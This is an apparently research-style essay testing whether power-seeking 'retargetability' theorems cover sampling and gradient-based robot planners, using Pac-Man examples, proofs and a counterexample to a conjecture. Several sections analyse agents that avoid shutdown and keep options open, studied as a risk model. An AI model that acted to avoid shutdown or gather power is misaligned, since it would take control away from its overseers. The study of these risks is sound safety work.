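# Do retargetability theorems apply to sampling and gradient-based trajectory optimizers?

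## What do retargetability theorems claim, and what is a trajectory optimizer?

Retargetability theorems apply to decision procedures that take an objective as an input. They imply that if shuffling the values inside the objective can always redirect a procedure from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, the procedure favours the larger set under most shufflings. AI safety researchers care about this because the larger set often contains the outcomes an agent can reach only if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. The theorems therefore serve as an argument that many kinds of AI system would tend to seek power.

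A trajectory optimizer, or planner for short, is an algorithm that searches for a sequence of actions that scores well under an objective, using a model to predict where each sequence leads. Much current research on robot control uses planners to choose the robot's actions.

Retargetability theorems have mostly been proved for decision procedures that choose from the full set of possible outcomes. A planner also selects for outcomes that score well under an objective, but it has to find them by trying out actions in the model and can miss some, so the theorems may not cover it.

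### Most versions of an objective

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options open. Real agents are rarely optimal outside small problems, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the result doesn't require optimality. On their account, it holds because changing an input can redirect the agent's choice. The input, which they call a parameter, is usually a utility function (a list that gives each outcome a number).

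"Retargetable" has a narrower sense here than "able to take on a new goal". Take any utility function under which the procedure favours the smaller set of outcomes. There must be a way to reshuffle that same function, with the same numbers attached to different outcomes, so that the procedure now favours the larger set. (The formal definition adds conditions on which reshufflings count.)

For concreteness, here is the case Turner and Tadepalli use, from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands at a fork with a ghost on his left. If he goes left he dies. If he goes right he lives, and can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Treat these as the only three outcomes, call death set A and the two fruits together set B, and give out the utilities 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do it:

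| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | B |

An agent that always takes the best outcome dies in two rows and survives in four. The particular values don't matter as long as they differ. If a utility function ranks the ghost highest, swapping the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's puts that fruit on top instead. So each function under which the agent dies yields two under which it survives. No two starting functions yield the same result, because undoing a swap recovers the original function. Survival is therefore optimal under at least twice as many permutations as death. With a thousand fruits instead of two, the same argument shows that survival is optimal under at least a thousand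 times as many.

Numbers like that are plausible in richer games. Turner and Tadepalli also analyze Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys and treasure while dodging traps. After a thousand steps, far more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room than for one who has stayed. For an agent that maximizes the value of the final screen, the first count divided by the second, rounded down, is a lower bound on the odds in favour of leaving.

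None of this requires the agent to be clever. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four rows of the table, because the ghost is worst in only two. An agent that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random gets fruit two-thirds of the time in every row, and it meets the definition trivially. The proofs extend to satisficers, which pick at random among outcomes that are good enough, to Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick better outcomes with exponentially higher probability, and to agents that draw a few outcomes uniformly at random and take the best. An agent that always heads for the ghost doesn't meet the definition, because reshuffling the utilities never changes its choice.

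"Most" is a count of permutations, all weighted equally, so it can't be used to predict what a given agent will do. If the designers assign 10 points to death, a Pac-Man that maximizes points walks into the ghost. Turner and colleagues grant in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

### Why the larger set counts as power

The counting argument doesn't use the concept of power. Turner and Tadepalli interpret the result in terms of power because Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive, which gives him options he would lose by dying.

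Behind this stands a definition from the earlier paper. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, in the sense in which money is power. To measure the power of a state $s$, they average over many reward functions $R$ the best an agent could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, when each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

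If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average reward of being stuck in one place. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. In Pac-Man, power is likewise 1/2 when the player is dead and 2/3 when the player is alive with two fruits still within reach.

So more outcomes and more power tend to go together, though they are different quantities. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going to the high-power state is a detour under most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals with very large payoffs can raise it without changing which option is best under the most goals.

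Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the interpretation further. Many decision problems represent shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere, which is why shutdown is not optimal under most reward functions. Thorstad proposes replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave, and in which it does nothing more harmful than count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2019 theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward functions. If one accepts this, engineers can easily avoid the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, one could reply that any sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply but points out that it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look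 suboptimal under most reward functions.

The objection seems right about the word "power", but it doesn't change the counting result that larger sets win under most permutations. Whether a larger set amounts to power depends on what is in it and on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. The Pac-Man example has three outcomes only because it lumps all deaths together. If it listed them separately by the number of pellets eaten beforehand, set A could easily become larger than set B.

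Power in this sense also differs from power over people. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking by one agent tends to disempower others, and Thorstad argues that an agent can put itself in a better position to achieve its goals without disempowering anybody. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so a general tendency towards power is no help in predicting what the agent will do. A planner that satisfies the premises of the theorems will land in larger sets under most permutations of its objective, but calling this power-seeking requires a further argument about the particular case.

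### Planning with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. It takes the current state and an action and returns a predicted next state. Feeding each prediction back in with the next action, until the sequence ends, produces a simulated future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says the field has no consensus on the term and proposes a broader definition based on compressing how the physical world changes.

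Planning then runs in a loop. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and a scoring function scores it. The planner uses the scores to decide what to propose next or when to stop. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes such a loop in an architecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which the agent carries out only the first step of the best-scoring plan and then plans again.

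The scoring function can be simple. In the planning experiments of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the robot's goal is an observation, such as a picture of the desired final scene. An encoder turns the current and goal observations into vectors, the world model predicts the vector at the end of the plan, and the plan's cost is the squared distance between that prediction and the goal vector. Engineers usually write costs, where lower is better, and negating a cost gives a utility, where higher is better, which is what the theorems use.

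The objective is a separate input to the planner, which matters for the theorems. An engineer can give the system a new task by changing the goal image, without changing the world model or the search algorithm. *Embodied AI Agents* lists this as an advantage of the approach, since one model can be reused for many tasks without retraining. Planners are therefore highly retargetable in the everyday sense. In the theorems' terms, the objective is the parameter and the planner is the decision procedure.

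Turner and Tadepalli expected sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable insofar as they can reliably find high-scoring outcomes. Their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge shows why this condition matters. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewards outside that room cannot affect what it learns, and no reshuffling of rewards can draw it out. Similarly, the reward for the fruit would not affect a planner that never comes across it.

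Plans usually consist of continuous quantities such as joint torques, so there are infinitely many possible plans, and planners simulate only a tiny fraction of them. In the experiments of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), two of the standard planners simulate 9,000 futures for each decision. The common planners differ in how they use a limited number of simulations.

**Random shooting** draws action sequences at random, runs each one through the model and keeps the best. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it because it is simple, and draws plans uniformly from the action space. According to *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), random shooting works poorly for long plans and many-jointed bodies because randomly chosen actions seldom produce meaningful behaviour.

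**The cross-entropy method (CEM)** also starts by drawing plans at random. It then keeps the best fraction of them (the elites), fits a new bell curve to the elites, draws new plans from that curve, and repeats. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes a version that returns the mean of the last curve, which may be a plan the search never tried.

**Model predictive path integral control (MPPI)** samples random variations of the current plan and replaces the plan with their weighted average. A variation's weight grows exponentially as its cost falls, and a temperature setting controls how sharply the weights favour better plans. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) contrasts this soft weighting with CEM's hard cutoff.

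**Gradient descent on a plan** calculates how a small change to each action would change the predicted cost, adjusts all the actions slightly to lower that cost, and repeats. The gradient planner in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) starts from a plan of all zeros and adds no noise, so it goes through the same sequence of plans every time it runs on a given problem.

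Researchers can choose among these optimizers in practice. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compares CEM, MPPI, a gradient solver and a refinement of CEM, all from one software library and at their default settings.

Two of these planners resemble choosers on Turner and Tadepalli's list. Random shooting is similar to the chooser that takes the best of a few random draws, and MPPI's exponential weights are similar to those of a Boltzmann-rational chooser. However, the choosers in the proofs draw or weight outcomes, while the planners draw, weight and average sequences of actions. Some outcomes may correspond to vastly more action sequences than others.

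Search can make a large difference in practice. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one gradient-based planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks, with the same world model and initial states, and changed only the random starting plans. The three runs solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent of the tasks. The planner solved 46 of the 50 tasks in at least one run, but it solved 24 of those in only one or two runs. The starting plans would not have affected a chooser that could see every outcome and pick the best.

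### An example with three regions

Counting permutations on a real robot is hopeless, so it helps to have a problem small enough to work out by hand. The one below is a construction for this purpose and does not come from Turner and Tadepalli. It keeps Pac-Man's three outcomes and shrinks the plan to a single number, $a$:

| Plan | Outcome | Set | Share of plans drawn from a standard normal distribution |
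|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ below −2 | Apple | B | 2.275% |
| $a$ from −2 to 2 | Ghost | A | 95.45% |
| $a$ above 2 | Cherry | B | 2.275% |

A plan's score is the utility of the outcome it leads to, and the utilities are again the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0. Assume the world model is perfect, so that any failure comes from the search. Planners that need a starting plan start from 0. Planners that sample draw their first plans from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is an ordinary setup. For instance, the MPPI algorithm in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* begins with a mean of zero and noise of standard deviation 1 on every entry of the plan.

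In this deliberately extreme example, set B has twice as many outcomes as set A, but a plan drawn from the planner's initial sampling distribution is about 21 times as likely to lead to A as to B. Turner and Tadepalli mention this kind of gap in a footnote about their random chooser, where they point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Their chooser picks the destination at random, so it would get fruit two times in three. A planner that drew one plan and carried it out would be like a driver turning the wheel at random. It would get fruit 4.55 per cent of the time and, because it doesn't use the utilities, it would favour the ghost under all six permutations.

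An ideal chooser picks from B in four of the six cases. In how many is each real planner more likely to end up in B than in A?

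## What do the proofs require of a decision procedure?

We can answer the question by working out what each planner does in all six cases, but that covers only the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in one small problem. A theorem could cover every list of utilities, and much larger problems, if the planner meets its premises.

The main theorem of Turner and Tadepalli has few premises, and they concern only what a procedure chooses, not how it works. But checking them directly requires knowing what the procedure would choose under many different objectives. Most of the proofs therefore start from a symmetry, which is a stronger condition but easier to check. Procedures that consider every outcome and treat them all alike have this symmetry, but planners that search through action sequences generally don't.

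### The theorem

Let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a procedure brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. Suppose there are $d$ outcomes and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ utilities. A permutation $\phi$ reorders this list into $\phi\cdot\theta$, and the orbit of $\theta$ is the set of all such reorderings. If only parameters in some set $\Theta$ are admissible, only the members of the orbit that lie in $\Theta$ count.

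Definition 3.2 makes "under most permutations" exact. The statement $f(B\mid\theta)\ge^n_{\text{most}:\Theta} f(A\mid\theta)$ means that for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$\big|\{\theta'\in\text{Orbit}_\Theta(\theta): f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|\;\ge\; n\,\big|\{\theta'\in\text{Orbit}_\Theta(\theta): f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|$$

In words, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. For the Pac-Man who takes the best outcome, four parameters favour B and two favour A, so $n=2$. Thorstad notes that most power-seeking theorems build on the same model.

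The definition ignores margins: an agent that gets fruit 51 per cent of the time counts as favouring B just as much as one that always gets fruit. Ties count for neither side, so a decision procedure can satisfy the definition even when most cases are ties. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, two outcomes always qualify. In the two cases where the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer always gets fruit. In the other four, it picks the ghost half the time. So B wins two cases, A wins none, and four are ties, which satisfies the definition for any $n$. The definition does guarantee that B is at least as likely as A in at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit.

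The next step is to define "retargetable". In the simple version, definition 3.3, there must be one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

The same $\phi$ must work every time. Suppose Pac-Man avoids the ghost only if the cherry is worth 10, the apple 5 and the ghost 0, and dies under the other five utility functions. Any of those five can be reshuffled into the one that saves him, so in the everyday sense someone can always redirect him. But Definition 3.3 rightly excludes him, because each of the five needs a different reshuffling and he still dies in five cases out of six.

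Definition 3.5 extends the idea to several permutations. A procedure is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity $n$ if, for each orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every member $\theta^A$ of the orbit that favours A:

1. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ favours B.
2. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ is admissible, meaning that it lies in $\Theta$.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same place: if $i\neq j$, then $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ for every $\theta'$ in the orbit that favours A.

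Theorem 3.6 states that such a procedure satisfies definition 3.2 with the same $n$. The proof is a count. Let $O_A$ be the members of an orbit that favour A, and $O_B$ those that favour B. Apply $\phi_1$ to everything in $O_A$. The results are admissible and favour B, so they lie in $O_B$. No two of them coincide, because undoing $\phi_1$ recovers the original. So $O_B$ contains a set as large as $O_A$. Applying $\phi_2$ gives another set of the same size, which by the third condition doesn't overlap with the first, and so on up to $\phi_n$:

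$$|O_B|\;\ge\;|\phi_1\cdot O_A\,\cup\dots\cup\,\phi_n\cdot O_A|\;=\;|\phi_1\cdot O_A|+\dots+|\phi_n\cdot O_A|\;=\;n\,|O_A|$$

The count fails without the third condition, as a case adapted from the appendix of Turner and Tadepalli shows. The ghost, cherry and apple have utilities 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Pac-Man heads for the ghost and dies when their respective utilities are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1). Otherwise he gets fruit. In all three fatal cases, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's saves him, and so does swapping it with the apple's. These six swaps produce only three distinct utility functions, each reached twice, so he survives as often as he dies, not twice as often.

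The theorem doesn't require the parameter to be a list of utilities, either. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers redirects it, so $n$ is 5, even though set B still contains just two outcomes. In general, $n$ is the number of ways to redirect a procedure, and the theorem doesn't relate that number to the size of B.

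### The symmetry condition

The tie comes from a separate argument, lemma B.9, which rests on a symmetry. For a permutation $\phi$ that relabels the outcomes and reshuffles the parameter in the same way, the symmetry condition is

$$f(X\mid\theta)=f(\phi\cdot X\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Suppose Pac-Man dies with probability 90% when the ghost is worth 10 and the cherry 5. If the two values are swapped, he must get the cherry with probability 90%. His choice may depend on the values in any way, but not on which outcome is called the ghost.

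Turner and Tadepalli call this property invariance under joint permutation. The lemma requires only that the right-hand side be at least as large as the left. But it uses only permutations that are their own inverses, such as swaps, so applying the inequality twice shows that the two sides are equal.

The lemma also needs B to contain $n$ copies of A. This means that there are $n$ self-undoing permutations such that $\phi_i$ turns A into a part of B, called $B_i$, and leaves every other copy $B_j$ as it was. In Pac-Man, swapping ghost and cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry} and doesn't affect {apple}. Swapping ghost and apple turns {ghost} into {apple} and doesn't affect {cherry}. So the fruits contain two copies of the ghost. (The lemma allows a slightly looser version, in which $B_i$ may be larger than the copy of A inside it.)

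Now suppose that $\theta$ favours A. Then

$$f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)=f(B_i\mid\theta)\le f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)=f(B_i\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)\le f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)$$

Both equalities follow from the symmetry condition. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that $\theta$ favours A. The other two inequalities hold because $B_i$ is part of B, so landing in B is at least as likely as landing in $B_i$. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ favours B, as definition 3.5 requires.

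The same tools show that different permutations never lead to the same parameter. Suppose they did, so that $\phi_i\cdot\theta'=\phi_j\cdot\theta''$ for some $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ that both favour A. Then

$$f(A\mid\theta'')=f(B_j\mid\phi_j\cdot\theta'')=f(B_j\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta')=f(B_j\mid\theta')\le f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')$$

The third equality holds because $\phi_i$ does not change $B_j$. So A is more likely under $\theta'$ than under $\theta''$. But $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ are interchangeable in this argument, so the same reasoning shows that A is more likely under $\theta''$ than under $\theta'$, a contradiction.

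That leaves admissibility. The lemma simply assumes that $\Theta$ is closed under permutation: if it contains a parameter, it contains every reshuffling of it.

### Choosing by expected utility

A decision rule picks from a set of available options, $C$, and its probability of picking a given option depends on what else is in $C$. Relabelling the outcomes also relabels $C$, so we need to check that the rule is still symmetric when $C$ is held fixed. Lemma B.10 shows that a rule that is symmetric when $C$ is relabelled along with everything else is also symmetric for a fixed $C$, provided that each swap leaves $C$ as a whole unchanged.

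This proviso is easy to satisfy when every option is a sure outcome and all of them are available, but it can fail when options are lotteries. Suppose Pac-Man can also choose a coin flip between ghost and apple. Swapping ghost and cherry turns that option into a coin flip between cherry and apple. If he can't choose that one, the relabelled problem differs from the original, and we can't use the symmetry to infer how he behaves in the original.

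Which rules are symmetric? Turner and Tadepalli identify a large class that they call EU-determined. The choice probabilities of such a rule depend only on the expected utilities of the options and on how many options there are. Write an option as a list $x$ of probabilities, one for each outcome, and the utilities as a list $u$. The expected utility is $x^\top u$, the sum of each probability times the matching utility. If $P_\phi$ is the matrix that carries out the permutation, then

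$$(P_\phi x)^\top(P_\phi u)=x^\top P_\phi^\top P_\phi\,u=x^\top u$$

Reordering both lists in the same way only changes the order of the products in the sum. The rule therefore receives the same numbers as before and chooses with the same probabilities. Theorem A.13 uses this to show that if a rule is EU-determined, B contains $n$ copies of A, and the swaps preserve the option set, then B wins at least $n$ times as often as A in every orbit.

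Proposition A.11 applies this kind of argument to seven rules. The table gives the probability that each rule picks the ghost in Pac-Man, with settings chosen for illustration. Each column covers two of the six permutations.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a best option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick at random among the best options | 100% | 0% | 0% |
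| Take a worst option | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Best of two uniform draws | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Quantilize, top half | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

The first two rules differ only when options tie for best. The first then counts all of them as optimal, while the second divides the probability among them. A quantilizer uses a base distribution that gives every option a weight, ranks the options, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. Every rule in the table except the satisficer, which has four ties, favours the ghost in two cases and the fruits in four.

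### Draws that are not uniform

Planners most closely resemble the sampling rules, and the proofs cover those rules only when every option has equal probability. This condition applies to the distribution the best-of-$k$ rule draws from and to the quantilizer's base distribution.

The proof for the best of $k$ draws needs this because it replaces each set of draws by its relabelled version and treats the two as equally likely. For example, drawing ghost and apple has to be as probable as drawing cherry and apple, so the step fails if the ghost comes up more often than the cherry.

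The conclusion can fail along with it. Suppose a quantilizer uses the weights from the three-region example, 95.45 per cent for the ghost and 2.275 per cent for each fruit, and picks from the top 10 per cent. Even when the ghost is the worst outcome, the two fruits fill only 4.55 of those 10 percentage points and the ghost fills the other 5.45. The quantilizer is therefore more likely to pick the ghost than a fruit under all six permutations.

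Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result for quantilizers still holds under a weaker requirement, that every option in B has at least as much weight as every option in A (Conjecture B.13). Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also leaves this as a conjecture, and no later publication appears to have settled it.

As worded, the conjecture is false. The following counterexample does not come from the literature, but it is small enough to check by hand. There are four options:

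- the ghost for certain, with weight 10 per cent. This is set A.
- the cherry for certain, with weight 11 per cent. This is set B.
- a coin flip between ghost and apple, with weight 1 per cent.
- a coin flip between cherry and apple, with weight 78 per cent.

Swapping ghost and cherry turns A into B and preserves the option set, and B has more weight than A, so all the premises hold with $n=1$. Let the quantilizer pick from the top 15 per cent, and let the utilities be 10, 9 and 0:

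| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Picks the certain ghost | Picks the certain cherry | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | A |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 66.7% | 0% | A |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 66.7% | 0% | A |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 26.7% | 73.3% | B |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0% | 73.3% | B |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0% | 0% | Neither |

A wins three cases and B wins two. The difference comes from the last row, where the coin flip between cherry and apple ranks first and, with 78 per cent of the weight, fills the whole top 15 per cent by itself. In the matching row for the ghost (9, 0, 10), the coin flip between ghost and apple also ranks first, but it has so little weight that the certain ghost is still in the top 15 per cent.

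The failure depends on options that belong to neither set. The conjecture is true if A is a single sure outcome and B contains all the other outcomes, also as sure options. If some outcome in B scored at least as well as the one in A, it would enter the top fraction no later and with at least as much weight, so the quantilizer couldn't favour A. The quantilizer therefore favours A only when A's outcome is strictly the best. Swapping that outcome's utility with the utility of any outcome in B makes the outcome in B the best. The new best outcome has at least as much weight as the old one, so the quantilizer favours B. Each swap puts a different outcome on top, so the resulting utility functions are all distinct.

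Even this repaired version is no help in the three-region example, because the ghost has about 42 times the weight of either fruit.

### What each premise is about

The premises behind these results fall into three groups:

| Premise | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Relabelling outcomes and parameter together leaves the probabilities unchanged | Procedure |
| A set is at least as likely as any of its parts | Procedure |
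| B contains $n$ copies of A | Environment |
| The swaps leave the option set unchanged | Environment |
| Every reshuffling of an admissible parameter is admissible | Parameter set |

Of the two premises on the procedure, the second is true of any probability, so the symmetry condition is the only real demand.

The premises about the environment require more than a larger number of options. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected utility can choose the ghost for certain, a 50–50 lottery between cherry and apple, or a 25–75 lottery between them. Set A contains only the ghost, and set B contains the two lotteries, so B has twice as many options. But relabelling the outcomes can't turn a certainty into a lottery, so B contains no copy of A. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes, and the agent chooses the ghost in the four where it is worth 10 or 9. A planner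 whose model predicts uncertain outcomes could have the same problem.

Proposition A.11 also assumes finitely many options, whereas a planner has infinitely many plans. Grouping the plans' results into finitely many outcomes, as the three-region example does, avoids this problem. Turner and Tadepalli note that theorem 3.6 itself doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

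The last premise holds automatically when $\Theta$ contains every possible list of utilities. It may not hold for the objectives that engineers write, because permuting the utilities in one such objective may not produce another.

### Swapping the ghost and the cherry

In the three-region example, the environment and the parameter set meet the theorems' requirements. There are three sure outcomes, the fruit outcomes contain two copies of the ghost outcome, and all six permutations are allowed. Whether the theorems apply therefore depends only on whether the planner satisfies the symmetry condition.

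A planner that keeps the best of its draws meets this requirement for one of the swaps, in which the apple and the cherry trade values. The apple and cherry regions are mirror images, and a normal distribution centred on 0 gives every plan the same density as its mirror image. Each set of draws therefore has an equally likely mirror image that gets the same scores after the swap as the original set got before it, so the planner is as likely to get the cherry before the swap as the apple after it.

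This swap doesn't help the proof because it leaves the ghost's value unchanged, so a planner that favoured the ghost before still does. The proof requires swapping the ghost with a fruit, and the symmetry fails for that swap. A planner that carries out the first plan it draws reaches the ghost 95.45 per cent of the time. If the ghost and cherry swap values, the symmetry condition requires the planner to reach the cherry just as often, but it does so only 2.275 per cent of the time. No other matching of plans can fix this, because a matching that preserves probabilities can't map a region containing 95.45 per cent of the draws to one containing 2.275 per cent.

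The asymmetry doesn't depend on the distribution being bell-shaped. If the planner drew plans uniformly from −3 to 3, the ghost would still get two-thirds of them. Drawing them uniformly from −6 to 6 would restore the symmetry, with exactly a third going to each region, but only because the three regions would then happen to be equally wide. The symmetry in proposition A.11 is a property of the decision rules themselves, whereas a planner's symmetry depends on both the proposal distribution and how plans lead to outcomes, so a designer can't establish it by inspecting the search algorithm alone.

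### Retargetable without the symmetry

The symmetry condition is sufficient but not necessary for retargetability, so a planner that violates it may still be retargetable. In a trivial example, Pac-Man ignores the utilities and picks the ghost 20 per cent of the time, the cherry 50 per cent and the apple 30 per cent. He violates the condition for every swap, yet he is more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost under all six permutations.

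*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) checks definition 3.5 directly for an agent that has learned some reward function consistent with its behaviour in training. Permuting the rewards of states the agent visited in training could make its behaviour there suboptimal, but we can freely permute the rewards of states it never visited. So $\Theta$ is closed under some permutations but not others, which is enough for definition 3.5, although lemma B.9 requires closure under all permutations.

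The agent then enters a new situation from which it cannot reach any of the training states. It can shut down, which leads to a final state that it visits once, or move on to other states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. All rewards are nonnegative. If shutting down is optimal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a revisitable state puts the larger of the two where the agent can collect it many times. Shutting down is then no longer optimal, as long as the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Each revisitable state for which this works supplies one permutation. If there are $n$ such states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the admissible reward functions.

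The symmetry condition requires that swapping the two states' rewards reverse the agent's choice, and it fails in this setting. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 1, the other state has a reward of 0.6, and future rewards count enough that staying in the other state is worth twice its reward. The agent avoids shutdown, since 1.2 is more than 1. If the rewards are swapped, it still avoids shutdown, since 2 is more than 0.6. This asymmetry does no harm here because it favours set B, but in the three-region example it favours set A.

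A procedure with an asymmetry in favour of A can still be retargetable if it is good enough at finding high-scoring outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use roughly this argument to prove that a simple trial-and-error learner is retargetable. For a planner in the three-region example, we can check the definition directly with two swaps. Whenever the planner favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's must make the planner more likely to end up with fruit than with the ghost, and so must swapping it with the apple's.

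## How good must an approximate planner be for the result to hold?

When every outcome belongs to either A or B and no two outcomes tie for best, the result holds if the planner finds the best outcome more than half the time under every permutation of the objective, including those that put the best outcome where the planner rarely searches. Neither a high average success rate nor a near-optimal score guarantees this.

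### Learning by trial and error

The learner that Turner and Tadepalli analyze has to choose a first move in Montezuma's Revenge. Set A contains only "down", and set B contains left, right, up and jump. Each move has a fixed reward, and the learner has 100 trials to find the best one. In most trials it repeats the move that looks best so far, but with probability $\epsilon$ it tries one of the other four at random. After the last trial it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. (Computer scientists call this an epsilon-greedy bandit algorithm.)

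A single try reveals a move's reward, so the learner misses the best move only if it never tries it. As long as some other move looks best, each trial has a chance of $\epsilon/4$ of hitting the one that really is. Over $T$ trials, lemma C.1 therefore gives

$$P(\text{settles on the best move})\;\ge\;1-\left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^T$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $T=100$, this is 92 per cent. If the learner favours down, down must be the best move, and swapping its reward with that of any other move redirects the learner to that move. There are four such swaps, so $n=4$ (proposition C.2).

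The appendix doesn't fix $\epsilon$, though, and the proof treats success after 100 trials as nearly certain. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the lemma guarantees only a 22 per cent chance of success, and the proposition can fail. Suppose the learner's initial estimates are all lower than the real rewards, but the estimate for down is the highest of them. The learner almost always starts with down, and then switches only if it happens to try a better move. The chance of that is about 22 per cent if down is the second-best move and 39 per cent if it is the third-best. So the learner favours down whenever down ranks in the top three, which happens in 72 of the 120 permutations, while the proposition allows at most 24.

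### Getting out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also consider the whole game, with a reward function that gives points for each item the player holds at the end. The items are keys, swords, torches and amulets. The parameter is a list of four numbers, one for each kind of item, and a permutation changes which kind has which value. The first room contains a key, and everything else is outside.

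If all four values are positive, at least three times as many permutations make an ideal maximizer leave the room as make it stay. DQN explores too poorly to leave the room, so it stays under every permutation. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from published tests in which DQN scored zero, meaning it hadn't even reached the key it needed to open the door.

An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the algorithm stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. They also say that the player can end up with both items, which are always worth more together than the key alone, so the swap is hardly necessary. Either way, the algorithm is retargetable because it can find what is outside the first room.

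They expect Go-Explore, the algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable because it is "probably" good at exploring under such rewards. They prove neither this nor their similar claim about reliable planners, and they don't say how reliable a planner must be.

### More than half the time

Suppose that A and B together contain every outcome and that no two outcomes tie for best. A planner then has the same $n$ as an ideal chooser if it finds the best outcome with probability above one half under every permutation in the orbit. This criterion follows from definition 3.2, although Turner and Tadepalli don't state it. The planner is more likely to end up in whichever of A and B contains the best outcome, so it favours A under exactly the same permutations as an ideal chooser.

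The planner only needs to reach an outcome in the same set as the best one. If the cherry is best and the planner finds the apple, the outcome is still in B. In the three-region example, the planner must reach a fruit more than half the time in the four cases where a fruit is best.

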